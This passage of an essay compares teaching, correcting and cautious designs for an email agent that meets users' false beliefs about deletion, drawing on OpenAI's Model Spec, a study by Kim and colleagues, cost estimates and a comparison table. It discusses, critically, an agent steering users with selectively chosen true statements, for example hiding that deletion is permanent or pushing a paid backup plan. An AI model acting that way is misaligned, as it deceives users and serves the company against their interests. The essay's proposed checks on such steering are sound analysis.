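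The Model Spec suggests that the agent should speak up. OpenAI wants models to be forthright about their capabilities, "especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". It also counts it as a kind of lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands. The user has just stated a false belief about the agent that one sentence would correct, so silence is hard to defend here, even if it does no harm today.

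When a user says nothing, by contrast, the agent hasn't created or confirmed a false belief, and it can't list every surprising thing about itself before it starts. If it treated each omission as dishonest, it would have to give a lecture the user didn't ask for.

Honesty about the product is also only a default in the spec that a developer can override with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but the example shows that a developer can deliberately leave a user with a false theory.

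According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the spec, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. Both changes concern cases like the remark about deletion.

### Privacy and steering

A teaching agent needs to remember what it has taught, or it will repeat explanations, such as how deletion works. Its record would show what the user knows, what they misunderstand and perhaps how quickly they learn. Someone might not want their employer to see a note that they don't understand the company's email system. The note could also be wrong, since agents have already stored suggestions as facts about the users who ignored them.

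Kim and colleagues recognise that a model's assumptions about its user can change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. An agent that classifies a user as a beginner might simplify its explanations and leave out the details the user needs to object.

A correcting agent doesn't need to store anything about the user's beliefs if its warning depends on the action. A cautious agent doesn't need to know those beliefs either, but it does need some idea of what the user cares about to give a good preview. To point out 12 emails from a law firm among thousands, for example, it has to infer that they may be important. It could make this inference during the task and then discard it.

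An agent that decides what to tell people can also influence what they let it do. It might truthfully say that archiving is slower and that most people never look at old mail again, but not that deletion is permanent. Many users would then choose deletion. The company could also have an interest in the choice. An agent might explain that deleted mail is gone for good unless the user upgrades to a plan with backups, even though free archiving would be enough.

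OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue as a goal of their own. In its example, a user with little money asks about a paid plan, and the approved reply is that the free one may be enough. But the rule is difficult to check in a private conversation, because a model can mislead a user by choosing which true statements to include.

Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, so that users can check their understanding. Outsiders could also use these summaries to see which facts an agent tends to leave out. Kim and colleagues' prediction test would help too, since people who had heard a one-sided explanation should be bad at predicting what the agent will delete.

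Cautious agents can also steer people. Whoever set the recovery period for deleted mail at 30 days decided for every user, and many users will never learn of it. A default is safer than a sales pitch, but people can object to it only if they know it exists.

### Interruptions and losses

Teaching can take less of a user's time than warnings or previews if they use the agent often. Suppose a lesson takes 15 minutes, while each session needs either a 10-second warning or a 20-second preview. Over 100 sessions, the warnings would take about 17 minutes and the previews about 33. Someone who uses the agent only twice would spend 20 seconds on warnings, so the lesson would not be worth their time.

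The lesson can also become outdated. If an update after 50 sessions changes how the agent handles deletion, the user needs a new one. The preview is still necessary because a user who has learned that deletion is permanent may still forget about the letters from their lawyer.

OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could lead to approval fatigue. This is less of a problem for an agent that relies on reversible actions than for a cautious one that relies on approval. An agent that archives a thousand emails can report this once at the end and save its questions for things it can't undo, such as sending a reply. The students who used OpenClaw wanted much the same.

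The three approaches also differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. If an agent has explained that deletion is permanent, the company can more easily blame the user for any loss. A warning also costs the company almost nothing, while a recovery system costs money to build and run.

Suppose 10,000 people use an agent that deletes mail permanently, and 1% of them each lose mail worth 200 euros, for a total loss of 20,000 euros. A recovery system that costs 0.10 euros per user would cost 1,000 euros. If it saved all of that mail, it would be well worth building, but a company that doesn't bear the losses has little financial reason to build it. The company may prefer to educate users by adding a sentence to the instructions.

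Some losses fall on people who never used the agent. If it forwards a confidential letter, the lawyer's other clients may suffer, and nobody warned or taught them anything. OpenAI's rules on side effects explicitly cover people other than the user. Permissions enforced by the harness offer better protection here than improving the user's theory.

### Different answers for the same inbox

Often the agents would behave in much the same way, but a few situations separate them:

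| Situation | Teaching agent | Correcting agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types only "clear out my inbox" | Explains what it can do with mail, then asks what the user wants | Archives without comment, or warns the user if it plans to delete | Archives and reports what it moved |
| The user says the agent can't delete anything while it is archiving | Corrects this | Lets it pass | Lets it pass |
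| The user asks for deletion and wrongly expects to get the mail back | Explains that deletion is permanent | Explains that deletion is permanent | Keeps the mail recoverable |
| The user wants an ex-partner's messages gone for good and thinks "clear out" means that | Explains the difference between archiving and deleting | Says that archiving will keep them | Archives them |
| The user has forgotten about the court case | Explains deletion, which may not remind them | Warns about deletion, which may not remind them | Keeps the letters recoverable, and may name the law firm in a preview |

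The ex-partner's messages are a problem for a cautious agent, because archiving them can harm a user who wants them destroyed. If the agent reports only that the inbox is clear, the user may believe they no longer exist. The forgotten court case is a problem for the other two agents, because a user who understands deletion perfectly can still lose the letters.

An agent could handle both by archiving the mail and then saying, "I've archived everything, so nothing is gone. Tell me if you want any of it permanently deleted." The harness can confirm the first sentence, and the second corrects the theory that the agent can only archive. The user with the ex-partner can ask for deletion, and the letters from the lawyer are still in the archive. Anyone who wants to know more can ask, and the agent should answer from its records where it can.

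The user can't learn from the message what a different agent will do next month. If that agent deletes mail without asking, only someone who has learned that agents differ would think to check its settings first.
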